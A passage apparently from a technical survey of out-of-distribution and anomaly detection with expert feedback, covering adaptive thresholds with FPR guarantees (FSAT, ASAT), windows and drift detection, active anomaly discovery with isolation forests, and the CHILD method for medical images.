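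*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives bounds that hold at all times and for all thresholds, even if each observation depends arbitrarily on the earlier ones. It replaces the fixed grid with one built from the data, in which each new observation splits the interval it falls into. The bound at a threshold widens with the number of splits around it, which grows only logarithmically for independent data. With a well-chosen tuning constant, this method would allow the first threshold after roughly 2,000 outliers.

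If the outlier distribution changes over time, these bounds apply to its average since the beginning, so they limit the average FPR rather than the current one. Hultberg and colleagues also show that the bounds can become useless when new observations depend on past ones. For example, an adversary who always places the next observation in the interval around a given threshold can keep the bound at that threshold above 100%.

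### The continuing workload

The expert's work doesn't end when the detector starts accepting inputs. Suppose 20% of inputs are outliers, the TPR is 80%, the FPR is 5% and p is 0.2. Of 1,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Accepted but reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ID inputs | 160 | 640 | 128 |
| 200 outliers | 190 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 130 |

The expert sees 350 + 130 = 480 inputs, or 48%, so the method saves about half the work in this case. With 2.5% outliers and the same error rates, the expert would still see 37.5%, mostly because of false alarms and sampling.

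Sampling also corrects some of the detector's mistakes, because when the expert labels an accepted input, the system uses the expert's answer instead of the classifier's. This corrects two of the ten outliers that the detector accepts, so only 4% of all outliers get an unchecked answer.

It is an inefficient way to find outliers, though. In the example, the expert reviews 65 accepted inputs for every outlier found among them. With 2.5% outliers, the expert would review 625 for each one found.

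A lower p reduces this work but makes each sampled outlier count more, which widens the margin. With p = 0.05 and an FPR of 5%, $c$ is about 2, so the margin is about as wide as it would be with half as many outliers and full review. Yamada and colleagues measured the effect on artificial scores. Their method also updates the score, but in this test it could only rescale and shift it, which normally leaves the ranking unchanged. Out of 100,000 inputs, 20% of them outliers, the expert labelled:

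| Sampling rate p | Labels | FPR at the end | TPR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36,235 | 4.0% | 86.8% |
| 0.10 | 39,257 | 4.2% | 87.4% |
| 0.20 | 46,229 | 4.2% | 87.4% |
| 0.40 | 59,535 | 4.3% | 87.5% |

Under stable conditions, 0.05 looks like a better choice than the 0.2 used in the main experiments. It needs a fifth fewer labels and lowers TPR by less than one percentage point. But the expert sees fewer accepted outliers when a new kind of outlier appears, so the method takes longer to react.

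### When the expert makes mistakes

The method assumes that every label is correct. Yamada and colleagues consider this reasonable when specialists do the labeling, but leave noisy labels to future work. The calculation above shows that even rare mistakes can matter.

Suppose the expert wrongly calls 1% of ID inputs outliers. Most of these mislabeled inputs have high scores, so they count as outliers that the detector accepted, each with a weight of 5. If 20% of inputs are outliers, the mistakes add about 6 to the 10 accepted outliers per 1,000 inputs, and the estimated FPR rises from 5% to about 8%. If only 2.5% are outliers, it rises to 26%. The method would then raise the threshold until the expert reviewed nearly everything.

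Mistaking ID inputs for outliers wastes work but isn't dangerous. The opposite mistake can be dangerous. If the expert labels some outliers as ID and the detector also accepts them, the estimated FPR will be too low and the true FPR can exceed its limit unnoticed. A second opinion on accepted inputs that the expert calls outliers would help only with the first kind of mistake, because accepted outliers that the expert labels as ID look like correct decisions.

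### Experiments with unchanging outliers

Vishwakarma and colleagues first tested the method on artificial scores with a mean of 5.5 for ID data and −6 for outliers, and a standard deviation of 4 for both. For these distributions, the usual threshold, set for a TPR of 95%, has an FPR of about 11%. The ideal threshold for an FPR of 5% has a TPR of 89%.

The experiments compared four rules: a fixed threshold, the adaptive method without a margin, the adaptive method with the heuristic margin, and the adaptive method with a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound that is valid for a single sample size but not for repeated checks. The FPR stayed above the 5% limit throughout with the fixed threshold, and it also exceeded the limit with the adaptive method without a margin. Both margins kept the FPR below 5%, and the heuristic one approached the ideal threshold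 faster. The failure of the version without a margin supports the theoretical argument, but ten runs are too few to show whether the heuristic margin keeps failures within its specified probability.

The method took much longer to approach the limit than to find its first threshold. The table shows the mean number of inputs and the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Share of outliers | FPR within 2.5 points of the limit | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
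|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,500 ± 2,495 | 9,004 ± 3,383 | 40,240 ± 37,751 |
| 10% | 17,312 ± 7,757 | 26,435 ± 14,361 | 50,748 ± 33,947 |
| 5% | 32,473 ± 20,262 | 39,864 ± 22,328 | 53,971 ± 20,816 |
| 2.5% | 37,534 ± 9,302 | 70,559 ± 35,056 | 93,011 ± 27,387 |

The spread is too wide for the averages to predict any single deployment well. When the margin is about one percentage point, a random error of half a point in the estimate greatly changes when the FPR crosses the limit.

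The times also don't follow the theory closely. If they depended only on the number of confirmed outliers, they would be eight times as long at 2.5% outliers as at 20%. The time to the first threshold fits this almost exactly, but the time to come within one point is only 2.3 times as long. Some runs may have reached that range by chance before they had enough labels to stay there.

On these scores, TPR rises more slowly as FPR approaches the 5% limit. TPR is 82% at an FPR of 2.5%, 87% at 4%, and 89% at 5%. An operator whose FPR stays at least one percentage point below the limit therefore loses only a few percentage points of TPR.

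For real images, Vishwakarma and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and outliers from the OpenOOD benchmark. They tried six scores:

- energy;
- KNN;
- ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing MSP;
- the Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class in feature space;
- SSD, a similar distance in a network trained without labels;
- VIM, which combines features and logits.

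The heuristic margin kept the FPR at or below 5% with different scores, and the TPR approached the best value possible for each score. Yamada and colleagues later repeated the test with energy and KNN on near-OOD images. FSAT again kept the FPR below 5%, while the fixed threshold gave a very high one.

With a poor score, the FPR stays within the limit, but the TPR at an FPR of 5% is low, so the expert reviews most of the inputs.

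### Changes that leave the FPR untouched

The FPR at a given threshold depends only on the outliers' scores, so the FPR and the ideal threshold stay the same if the ID data change or outliers become more or less common. This is a major advantage over the guarantees without expert labels, where drift in the ID data can make the estimated FPR wrong.

Vishwakarma and colleagues confirmed this by lowering the mean ID score from 5.5 to 5 halfway through a run, with the outliers' mean fixed at −5. This lowered the best possible TPR from about 84% to 80%. The FPR stayed the same, and the method continued as before.

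Such changes still affect the workload, but they don't push missed outliers above the limit. When the ID scores fall, the detector flags more ID inputs. When outliers become rarer, new outlier labels arrive more slowly, so the margin takes longer to shrink.

### When the outliers change

A new kind of outlier can break the guarantee. In one experiment, the outliers' mean score rose from −6 to −5 after 50,000 inputs. This raised the FPR at the old ideal threshold from 5% to about 8%. The new ideal threshold was one unit higher, which lowered the TPR from 89% to 84%.

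The estimate reacts slowly because it still includes the old outliers. If 20% of inputs are outliers, about 10,000 outliers arrive before the change. After another 50,000 inputs, these still make up half of the outliers in the estimate. A threshold with an average FPR of 5% over both halves has an FPR of about 6.3% on the new outliers. The heuristic margin would reduce this to roughly 5.3%, which is still above the limit.

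Yamada and colleagues switched between far-OOD and near-OOD images in both directions. The FPR exceeded 5% after the switch to near-OOD images, which are harder to detect, but not after the switch to far-OOD images, for which the old threshold was stricter than necessary.

### Windows

To adapt faster, Vishwakarma and colleagues compute the estimate and the margin from only a window of the most recent confirmed outliers. A small window drops old outliers quickly but leaves the margin permanently wide. The table shows this trade-off for the artificial scores before the change, using the heuristic margin with 20% outliers and p = 0.2.

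| Outliers in the window | Smallest margin | Resulting FPR | Resulting TPR | Inputs needed to replace the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9% | 79% | About 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 points | 3.5% | 86% | About 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 3.9% | 87% | About 50,000 |
| No window | Shrinks towards 0 | Approaches 5% | Approaches 89% | Never replaced |

If outliers made up 2.5% of the inputs, replacing the window would take eight times as long. A window of 5,000 outliers would then cover about 200,000 inputs, so it would hardly help against sudden changes.

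The theorem doesn't cover windows, but in the experiments, windows of 5,000 and 10,000 brought the FPR back below 5% sooner than using all the data. This also held when the outliers changed from digits, house numbers and textures to near-OOD photographs. The FPR still exceeded 5% for a time after each change. A window can shorten this period but not remove it, because the expert has to see some of the new outliers before the estimate can change.

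*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes another way to use recent data. Its controller requests labels for a uniform sample from a window of recent inputs, and chooses the sample size based on the evidence of drift and the available budget. Uniform sampling allows a valid bound on the average loss in the window with few assumptions about how the data changed. Estimating the FPR this way would take many labels when outliers are rare. If 2.5% of inputs are outliers, 1,000 labels would include only about 25 of them. FSAT gets most of its outliers from flagged inputs, where they are much more common.

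### Detecting a change and starting again

Vishwakarma and colleagues also propose a test for changes. It signals a change when the estimated FPR at the previous threshold, minus the margin, is above α, meaning that even the lower end of the confidence interval exceeds the limit.

The test can miss changes that matter. With a window of 5,000, the artificial change raises the FPR from 3.5% to about 6% if the threshold stays the same. The lower end of the interval would then be about 4.4%, so the test would detect the change only if the estimate happened to be too high.

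The test as printed would also almost never signal a change if the threshold moved after every input. It uses the threshold from one step earlier, which the method chose so that the estimate plus the margin was within the limit, and a single new label can't normally move the estimate by two margins. The experiments do report detections, so the software presumably compares against an older threshold. An implementation should keep a reference threshold fixed for more than one step.

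After a detection, the operator can either let new outliers gradually replace the old ones in the window or restart. A restart empties the window and sends every input to the expert again. The FPR immediately falls to zero, but so does the TPR. With the heuristic margin, the expert must then confirm about 330 more outliers, which takes about 1,660 inputs if 20% of them are outliers and 13,300 if 2.5% are.

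For the experiments with restarts, Vishwakarma and colleagues showed, out of ten runs, the one with the median detection time. Without a window, the method detected the change late. With a window of 5,000, it detected the change early but never came close to the ideal threshold. They considered a window of 10,000 a good compromise. That choice fits a stream with 20% outliers and one moderate change. A system with rarer outliers or more frequent changes would need a smaller window.

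Restarting is the safer choice where a missed outlier is dangerous, but it helps only once the test has detected the change.

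## Updating the score and the threshold together

An adaptive threshold can keep the FPR within its limit, but it can't improve a poor score. Yamada and colleagues therefore use the expert's labels both to set the threshold and to train a new score. They call their method ASAT, for "adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold".

### How overlap limits the TPR

Suppose ID and OOD scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. If the FPR must not exceed α, the highest possible TPR is

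$$\text{TPR} = \Phi(d - z_\alpha)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for α = 5%).

| Distance between the means | AUROC | Best TPR at an FPR of 5% | Best TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

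Despite an AUROC of 92%, this detector sends more than a third of ID inputs to the expert when the FPR limit is 5%. More labels can bring the threshold closer to its ideal value but can't raise the TPR above 64%.

A different score may allow a higher TPR at the same FPR. Suppose each input has two independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and both have a mean of 0 for ID inputs and −2 for outliers. A score that uses only the first feature has a TPR of 64% at an FPR of 5%. If the score is the sum of the features, its means for ID inputs and outliers are 2.83 standard deviations apart, and the TPR is 88% at the same FPR.

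No score can do better in this example, because the sum ranks inputs by the ratio of ID density to OOD density. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out, this likelihood ratio gives the best trade-off between the two errors at every threshold. But the ratio depends on the density of the outliers, which nobody knows before deployment. Energy and KNN use only ID data, so they may be far from the best score for the outliers that appear.

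### Training a new score

ASAT starts with an existing score, such as energy, and collects labels in the same way as FSAT. It also stores the features of each confirmed outlier, because a new score will rank the outliers differently. Once the expert has confirmed enough new outliers, ASAT takes three steps:

1. Train a small network that turns the classifier's features into a score, along with a threshold for it.
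2. Discard that threshold and compute a safe one from the estimated FPR and a margin, as FSAT does.
3. Deploy the new score if its TPR at the safe threshold is clearly higher than that of the current score. Otherwise, keep the current score.

If $\phi(x)$ are the classifier's features, the new score is

$$g(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1\phi(x))$$

Training changes only the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. This takes little computation and leaves the classifier's own predictions as they were.

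Ideally, training would maximise the TPR while keeping the FPR below its limit. Both rates count yes-or-no decisions, so ASAT, like WOODS, replaces each decision with a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-\kappa z})$. It then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in \text{ID}} \sigma\big(g(x)-\tau\big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\sigma\big(g(x_i)-\tau\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The first sum runs over $n$ stored ID examples and gives a smooth TPR. The second runs over the confirmed outliers $x_i$, with the same weights $w_i$ as in the FPR estimate, and gives a smooth FPR.

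The experiments use κ = 50 and β = 1.5. An input 0.1 above the threshold then counts as 99% accepted, and one 0.01 above it counts as 62% accepted. The sigmoid is steep only near the threshold, so training concentrates on inputs that could easily cross it. An outlier that already scores far below the threshold has almost no effect on training.

With β = 1.5, training raises the FPR by one percentage point only if the TPR rises by at least 1.5 points. This doesn't keep the FPR below any particular limit. For the normal distributions in the table, the resulting FPR is 11% if the means are two standard deviations apart, 5% if three and 2% if four. ASAT therefore has to discard the threshold from training and compute a safe one.

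### Deploying only clear improvements

The new score replaces the current one only if

$$\widehat{\text{TPR}}_{\text{new}} - 2\zeta > \widehat{\text{TPR}}_{\text{current}}, \qquad \zeta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

With δ = 0.2 and 10,000 ID examples, ζ is 1.5 percentage points, so a new score's measured TPR must be more than 3 points higher than the current score's. The first version of *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) had a looser rule. It added 2ζ instead of subtracting it, so a new score could replace the current one even if its measured TPR was almost 3 points lower.

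Even the stricter rule may accept scores that are no better, because ASAT measures the TPR on the ID examples it used to train the network, and a network usually does better on those than on new ones. The FPR limit still holds, but the expert can get more false alarms than expected. Measuring the TPR on separate ID examples would easily solve the problem, since ID data are plentiful.

### How the training differs from outlier exposure

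Outlier exposure also trains on outliers, but at a different stage and for a different purpose.

| | Outlier exposure | ASAT |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The classifier | A small network that uses the classifier's features |
| Outliers | A large auxiliary set | Outliers confirmed by the expert in deployment |
| When | Before deployment | Repeatedly during deployment |
| Goal for outliers | Uniform class probabilities | Scores below the threshold |

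ASAT's outliers come from the right distribution, but it has few at first, and the expert has to find them. Outlier exposure can help from the first input, though its auxiliary outliers may differ from the real ones. If the real outliers change, outlier exposure requires retraining the classifier, which Vishwakarma and colleagues consider too resource-intensive to do regularly.

Unlike outlier exposure, ASAT can't change the classifier's features. If the classifier gives two bird species nearly identical features, no small network that uses those features can reliably tell them apart. A developer could combine the methods by first training the classifier with outlier exposure and then running ASAT on its features.

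### Why the labels should come from an expert

Some detectors update themselves without labels by adding the most outlier-like inputs to a stored collection and comparing later inputs with it. Balachandran studied how this can go wrong when outliers are rare and arrive in bursts. Many batches then contain no outliers, so the detector stores unusual ID inputs instead. This makes other ID inputs look more like outliers, and the detector stores more of them.

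Let ρ be the share of ID inputs in the collection, and suppose the next stored input is ID with probability $a + b\rho$. If $b$ is below 1, the share settles at

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With $a$ = 0.045, this is 9% if $b$ = 0.5 but 90% if $b$ = 0.95. Balachandran measured values of $b$ around 0.95. In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, more than 90% of the supposed outliers in the collection were ID inputs. The detector's AUROC was on average 16 percentage points lower than without updates.

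Expert labels prevent this feedback because they don't depend on the detector's score. The score still influences which inputs the expert sees, but the weights correct for that.

### Why ASAT needs fresh outliers to estimate the FPR

FSAT's score was fixed before the outliers arrived, so every confirmed outlier is a fair test of it. ASAT trains the new score to put the known outliers below the threshold, so testing it on those same outliers can underestimate its FPR.

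Suppose training could choose among 100 unrelated scores that all have a true FPR of 5%. FPR estimates from 330 outliers would have a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, and the lowest of the 100 would typically be about 2%. A network has far more freedom than this. The ResNet-18 classifier in the experiments has 512 features, and a linear function of 512 features can usually assign any scores to any 100 outliers. The ID examples restrict this freedom, but the training outliers still aren't a fair test of the FPR.

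Yamada and colleagues widen the theoretical margin as the number of deployed scores grows. The wider margin is enough for scores chosen before seeing the outliers, but their method chooses scores afterwards, through training. The first version of the paper still claimed the guarantee for this procedure. The current version proves it for a "calibration-safe" variant, which estimates a new score's FPR using only outliers that arrive after that score is trained. This variant keeps using the old score and its threshold until the new score has a safe threshold.

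While the new score waits, the old one determines which inputs the expert sees. This does not bias the test, because each new outlier still counts once on average. For the new score $g$ and a threshold τ, the quantity

$$w_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)>\tau\} - \text{FPR}(g,\tau)\big)$$

therefore has mean zero. The sum of these quantities is a martingale, and dividing it by the total weight gives the error of the FPR estimate.

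This is why ASAT divides by the total weight instead of the number of confirmed outliers, which the original FSAT formula uses. The difference is small for a detector that accepts 5% of outliers. For one that accepts 30%, with a sampling rate of 20%, the original formula gives 39%, which can make the threshold unnecessarily high.

### The cost of separate calibration

The calibration-safe variant needs a new set of outliers for every score. In tests on artificial scores, ASAT found its first threshold after about 500 confirmed outliers. If each new score needs at least that many, the variant has to wait for at least about 2,500 inputs per score when 20% of inputs are outliers, and 10,000 when 5% are.

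A useful threshold takes longer to reach. When the margin has just fallen to 5 percentage points, the estimated FPR must be almost zero, which requires a high threshold and gives a low TPR. Reducing the heuristic margin to 2.5 points takes roughly 3,000 outliers. Until then, even a much better score may have a lower TPR than the score it is meant to replace.

The expert has to label each outlier only once, because the same label can help calibrate one score and later train another. The main drawback is that the expert keeps reviewing the old score's false alarms while the new score is being calibrated. If another score replaced the waiting one after every 100 outliers, no score would ever finish calibration. To avoid this, operators could calibrate several scores at once or retrain less often.

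The proven margin requires far more confirmed outliers. With α = 5%, δ = 0.2 and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the detector needs about 29,000 of them before it can accept anything, even with the initial score, compared with 17,000 for FSAT. A stream of 100,000 inputs with 20% outliers contains only 20,000 outliers.

None of the experiments use the calibration-safe variant, so they test a different procedure from the one the proof supports. They reuse the training outliers to estimate the FPR, deploy new scores immediately and use a heuristic margin, which is 1.3 times as wide as FSAT's for the same data to allow for the changing scores. Yamada and colleagues leave open why reusing the outliers works well in practice.

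### Results with unchanging outliers

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with outliers from the OpenOOD benchmark. Outliers made up 20% of the stream, the FPR limit was 5%, and the expert saw 20% of accepted inputs. The outliers came from CIFAR-100 in one test and from a mixture of CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365 in another. ASAT retrained after every 100 confirmed outliers up to 2,000, then every 500 for the next 10,000, and every 1,000 after that.

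Yamada and colleagues ran each test five times, starting from either the energy or the KNN score. ASAT and FSAT both kept the FPR below 5%. ASAT's TPR was lower at first because its margin was wider, but it later overtook FSAT's in all four tests and exceeded the best TPR that FSAT's fixed score could reach at an FPR of 5%.

When both methods started from energy, the paper reports "over a 40% improvement in TPR" by the end. It doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. From a TPR of 50%, for example, a 40% relative increase would give 70%, while 40 percentage points would give 90%. Either would greatly reduce the expert's work.

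Two features of the experiments favour ASAT. Its final score was trained on the same kinds of outlier it was tested on, as one would expect in a stable deployment. Yamada and colleagues also chose the training settings in advance by searching a grid of 22,400 combinations on ID and OOD data, which an operator who hasn't yet seen any outliers couldn't do.

They also compared ASAT with an ordinary binary classifier trained on the collected ID and OOD inputs. The classifier exceeded the 5% FPR limit, which shows why the safe threshold is necessary. But the test doesn't show that ASAT's training objective is better. An ideal binary classifier ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, so it might do equally well if it used ASAT's threshold step. A fairer test would give both methods that step.

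A test on artificial scores shows how the FPR limit affects the wait and the final result. Outliers again made up 20% of the stream, and each run had 100,000 inputs.

| FPR limit | Inputs before the first threshold | Final FPR | Final TPR | Best possible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 0.2% | 49.6% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 4.2% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 672 | 9.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 209 | 19.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

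With a 1% limit, the expert reviewed every input for almost two-thirds of the run. On the same artificial scores with a 5% limit, FSAT found its first threshold after 1,770 inputs and ASAT after 2,534. ASAT's extra wait brought no benefit because its new score can improve the ranking only by combining several features differently, and these inputs had only one feature.

### Other scores, classifiers and datasets

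Yamada and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with five more starting scores: the Mahalanobis distance, VIM, ODIN, ASH and SHE. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score, and SHE compares an input's features with stored patterns from ID data. The researchers also used CIFAR-100 as the ID data, with CIFAR-10 or Places365 as the outliers.

A larger test used the thousand ImageNet classes as ID data and features from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The outliers came from OpenImage-O, and the starting scores were KNN and the Mahalanobis distance. ASAT again had a higher TPR than FSAT and kept the FPR within its limit. This suggests that the small network can work with features from a very different architecture. However, the test used only one outlier dataset, with no change during the run, so it gives little evidence about near-OOD inputs or new kinds of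 outlier.

Operators also have to choose how often to retrain. With Places365 as the outliers, Yamada and colleagues retrained after every 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 confirmed outliers. With more frequent retraining, the system adapted faster and reached a better TPR but needed more computation. They used the narrower FSAT margin at every frequency, knowing it was too small for a strict guarantee. The heuristic margin has no term for the number of updates, so an operator who retrains more often has to widen it by hand.

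### The cost of specialising on past outliers

A score that fits the current outliers well may miss the next kind. In the example with two features, suppose new outliers have a mean of −2 in the first feature and +2 in the second. Their sum has the same distribution as that of ID inputs, so the score that was best for the old outliers can't distinguish the new ones from ID data at all. If the thresholds stay the same, the results are:

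| Score | TPR | FPR, old outliers | FPR, new outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 64% | 5% | 5% |
| Sum of both features | 88% | 5% | 88% |

The expert also sees fewer of the new outliers when the detector uses the sum. With a sampling rate of 20%, about 29 of every 100 reach the expert, compared with 96 when the detector uses the first feature. The sum, which was the better score for the old outliers, therefore makes more mistakes after the change and provides fewer labels for correcting them.

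Yamada and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem. They changed the outliers after 50,000 inputs and used only a window of recent confirmed outliers for both training and FPR estimation. When the outliers changed from Places365 to CIFAR-100, ASAT initially exceeded the FPR limit by more than FSAT did. It then quickly brought the FPR back below 5%, and its TPR was higher than FSAT's before and after the change. Smaller windows shortened the violation but limited the final TPR.

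The reported FPR in these experiments probably understates the peak, because it is averaged over the last 50,000 inputs. Suppose the FPR jumps from 4% to 30%. After 5,000 more inputs, nine-tenths of the averaging window still predates the change, so the reported FPR is only 6.6%. An operator concerned about a sudden run of missed outliers would need a much shorter window.

Training on a window may also cause a problem when an old kind of outlier returns. Once its examples have left the window, the training loss no longer keeps their scores low, whereas a fixed score would still rank them as before. Keeping a small sample of every kind of outlier seen so far could reduce this risk, but the FPR estimate should still reflect the current mixture.

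## Working with a small review budget

The guarantees based on expert labels require someone to review every flagged input and a share of the accepted ones, and often there isn't enough time. An astronomer may be able to follow up 40 objects out of 2,000, and a hospital may let physicians label only one image in twenty for the detector. Retraining may be impractical too, because the people who see the model's mistakes usually can't change the model. Without retraining, the labels can still change how the detector combines, shifts or compares the features it already has.

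### Active anomaly discovery

One approach is to show an analyst the most unusual case in a collection, adjust the detector according to the answer, and repeat. Das, Wong and colleagues (2016) called this active anomaly discovery in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*. It aims to find as many true anomalies as possible within the budget, which they expected to be under 100 reviews for most applications. It isn't designed to classify future inputs accurately.

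The analyst is needed because unusual cases are often uninteresting. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer's password file. Programs access this file differently from other files, so a detector ranks it as anomalous, but a security analyst knows why and doesn't want to see it.

The 2016 method combines many simple density estimates, each made along one random direction in the data. The estimates start with equal weights. After each of the analyst's answers, the method tries to adjust the weights so that confirmed anomalies rank among the most unusual 3% of cases and false alarms rank below them, while keeping the weights close to equal. If the analyst has found only false alarms so far, the case at the 3% boundary stands in for a confirmed anomaly. In the tests by Das and colleagues, the method always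 found more anomalies than the same detector without feedback.

*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) applied the idea to isolation forests, and Siddiqui and colleagues then found a much simpler update for these forests. An isolation forest is a set of decision trees that each split the data at random values of random features until every case is alone. Unusual cases tend to need fewer splits, so a case can be scored by the length of its path through the trees.

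If every branch $e$ has a weight $w_e$, the score is the sum of the weights along the path:

$$S(x) = \sum_e w_e\,\phi_e(x)$$

where $\phi_e(x)$ is 1 if the case passes along the branch and 0 otherwise. All weights start at 1. The analyst reviews the case with the lowest score, and the method then updates the branches on its path:

$$w_e \leftarrow \begin{cases} w_e - 1 & \text{if the case is an anomaly of interest}\\ w_e + 1 & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

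Negative branch weights count as zero. Suppose there is one tree, and each branch starts with a weight of 1. Case A passes along branches 1 and 2, B along 1, 3 and 4, and C along 5, 6 and 7. Adding up the weights gives scores of 2, 3 and 3, and the analyst sees A first because it has the lowest score. If A is uninteresting, the weights of branches 1 and 2 rise to 2. B then scores 4 and C still scores 3, so C comes next. If A is a real anomaly, the two weights fall to 0. B then scores 2 because it shares branch 1 with A, so B comes next.

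Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on activity logs from three computers that a team of testers had attacked. The "entities" in the table are processes, files and network connections. The last two columns give the average number of reviews before the analyst saw the first malicious entity.

| Computer | Entities | Malicious entities | Reviews without feedback | Reviews with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
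| 1 | 137,000 | 42 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 372,000 | 51 | 61.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 51 | 41.4 | 21.0 |

The answers came from the known details of the attacks, so a real analyst might do worse. The method also missed some malicious entities, because many behaved normally. But the first discovery is still very useful, because an investigator can trace the rest of the attack from it.

### What the feedback teaches the detector

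Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019) tried active anomaly discovery with human experts in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*. They used records of brightness over time for 1,999 objects in a supernova catalogue. Two supernova specialists who had not worked on the method judged 40 candidates from each of three approaches. They found 11 anomalies with active anomaly discovery, 6 with an ordinary isolation forest and 2 with random selection.

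The difference of five is probably somewhat inflated. Ishida and colleagues tried several ways of describing the brightness records and reported the one with the largest improvement. Also, one of the 11 anomalies looked unusual because of faulty measurements in the catalogue.

Five of the 11 were the same rare type of supernova. The same pattern was much stronger in a test on simulated data with three kinds of anomaly, where each method could select 145 of 7,223 objects.

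| Kind of anomaly | Present | Found by isolation forest | Found with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-instability supernovae | 184 | 4 | 112 |
| Binary microlensing events | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| 1991bg-type supernovae | 47 | 0 | 0 |

Feedback raised the number of anomalies found from 11 to 117, but almost all of the increase came from one kind of anomaly. The method with feedback found slightly fewer microlensing events than the ordinary forest. When only microlensing events counted as anomalies, it found 11. Feedback therefore works well for an analyst who wants more examples of something already found, but one who wants to find every kind of anomaly should reserve some reviews for cases chosen without it.

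Astronomers still use the method, which is included in the SNAD project's software library (*SNAD*, 2026). *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) extends it to streaming data that change over time.

### CHILD: physician feedback on a stream

A hospital must make a decision about each image when it arrives, so it can't rank all its future images and start with the strangest. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed *CHILD* for this situation, with a limit on the share of images that physicians review. It works on top of an existing detector without changing the network.

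For each new image, CHILD does the following:

1. Compute the existing detector's score and correct it using the cases that physicians have already reviewed.
2. Use the scores seen so far to estimate a boundary between ID and OOD.
3. If the image lies just on the ID side of the boundary and the budget allows, ask a physician for a diagnosis.
4. Store the image's features in one cache if the diagnosis is among the classifier's classes, and in another if it isn't.

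The boundary comes from Otsu's method, a technique from 1975 for separating the dark and light parts of an image. It tries every threshold τ and picks the one that maximises

$$q(1-q)\,(m_{\text{high}}-m_{\text{low}})^2$$

where $q$ is the share of scores below the threshold, and $m_{\text{low}}$ and $m_{\text{high}}$ are the average scores on each side. For the scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.25)² = 0.073. No other split gives more than 0.049.

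Otsu's method needs no labels, but it assumes that the scores form two groups. If there were no outliers and the ID scores were normally distributed, it would put the boundary at their mean, and physicians would spend their time on ordinary images. Something similar could happen when outliers are very rare. The experiments don't settle this, and in one of them 158 of the 198 disease categories were outliers.

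CHILD selects images for expert review if they score between the boundary τ and τ + Δ, where Δ is the distance from the lowest score so far to the score that 1% of past images fall below. If the lowest score is 0.10, the 1% score is 0.16 and τ is 0.50, it selects images scoring between 0.50 and 0.56. Ye and colleagues chose the ID side of the boundary because the most dangerous errors are outliers that the detector accepts. Because the interval's width depends on the single lowest score, one corrupted image with a score of −1 would increase it from 0.06 to 1.16.

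### One score update

To correct a score, CHILD finds the most similar image in each cache. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If $c_{\text{ID}}$ and $c_{\text{OOD}}$ are the two highest similarities, the new score is

$$S_{\text{new}}(x) = S(x) + \beta\,\big(c_{\text{ID}} - c_{\text{OOD}} + H\big)$$

$H$ is zero if no similarity reaches 0.8. Otherwise, it is +1 if the ID case is closer and −1 if the OOD case is closer. The experiments use β = 0.08.

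Suppose an image has a score of 0.55, a similarity of 0.60 to the nearest ID case and 0.85 to the nearest OOD case. The difference is −0.25 and $H$ is −1, so the new score is 0.55 + 0.08 × (−1.25) = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector now flags the image, which it would otherwise have accepted. If the similarity to the OOD case were 0.75, $H$ would be 0 and the score would fall only to 0.538.

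The stronger shift therefore accounts for most of the change in the score, and its direction can depend on a tiny difference in similarity. With similarities of 0.91 and 0.90, the score rises by 0.081 if the ID case is closer and falls by 0.081 if the OOD case is. Near-OOD images are likely to produce such near ties because they resemble the known classes. A wrong diagnosis would also affect similar images for as long as it stayed in the cache.

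### How much the choice of images matters

Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on two collections of skin images (ISIC-4 and Skin-40) and two of microscope images of tissue, from colorectal cancer (NCT-CRC) and breast tumours (BreakHis). They started from OODD, a detector that adapts to incoming images without labels. The review budget was 5% of the images. They used benchmark labels in place of physicians' labels, and each label could affect only later images.

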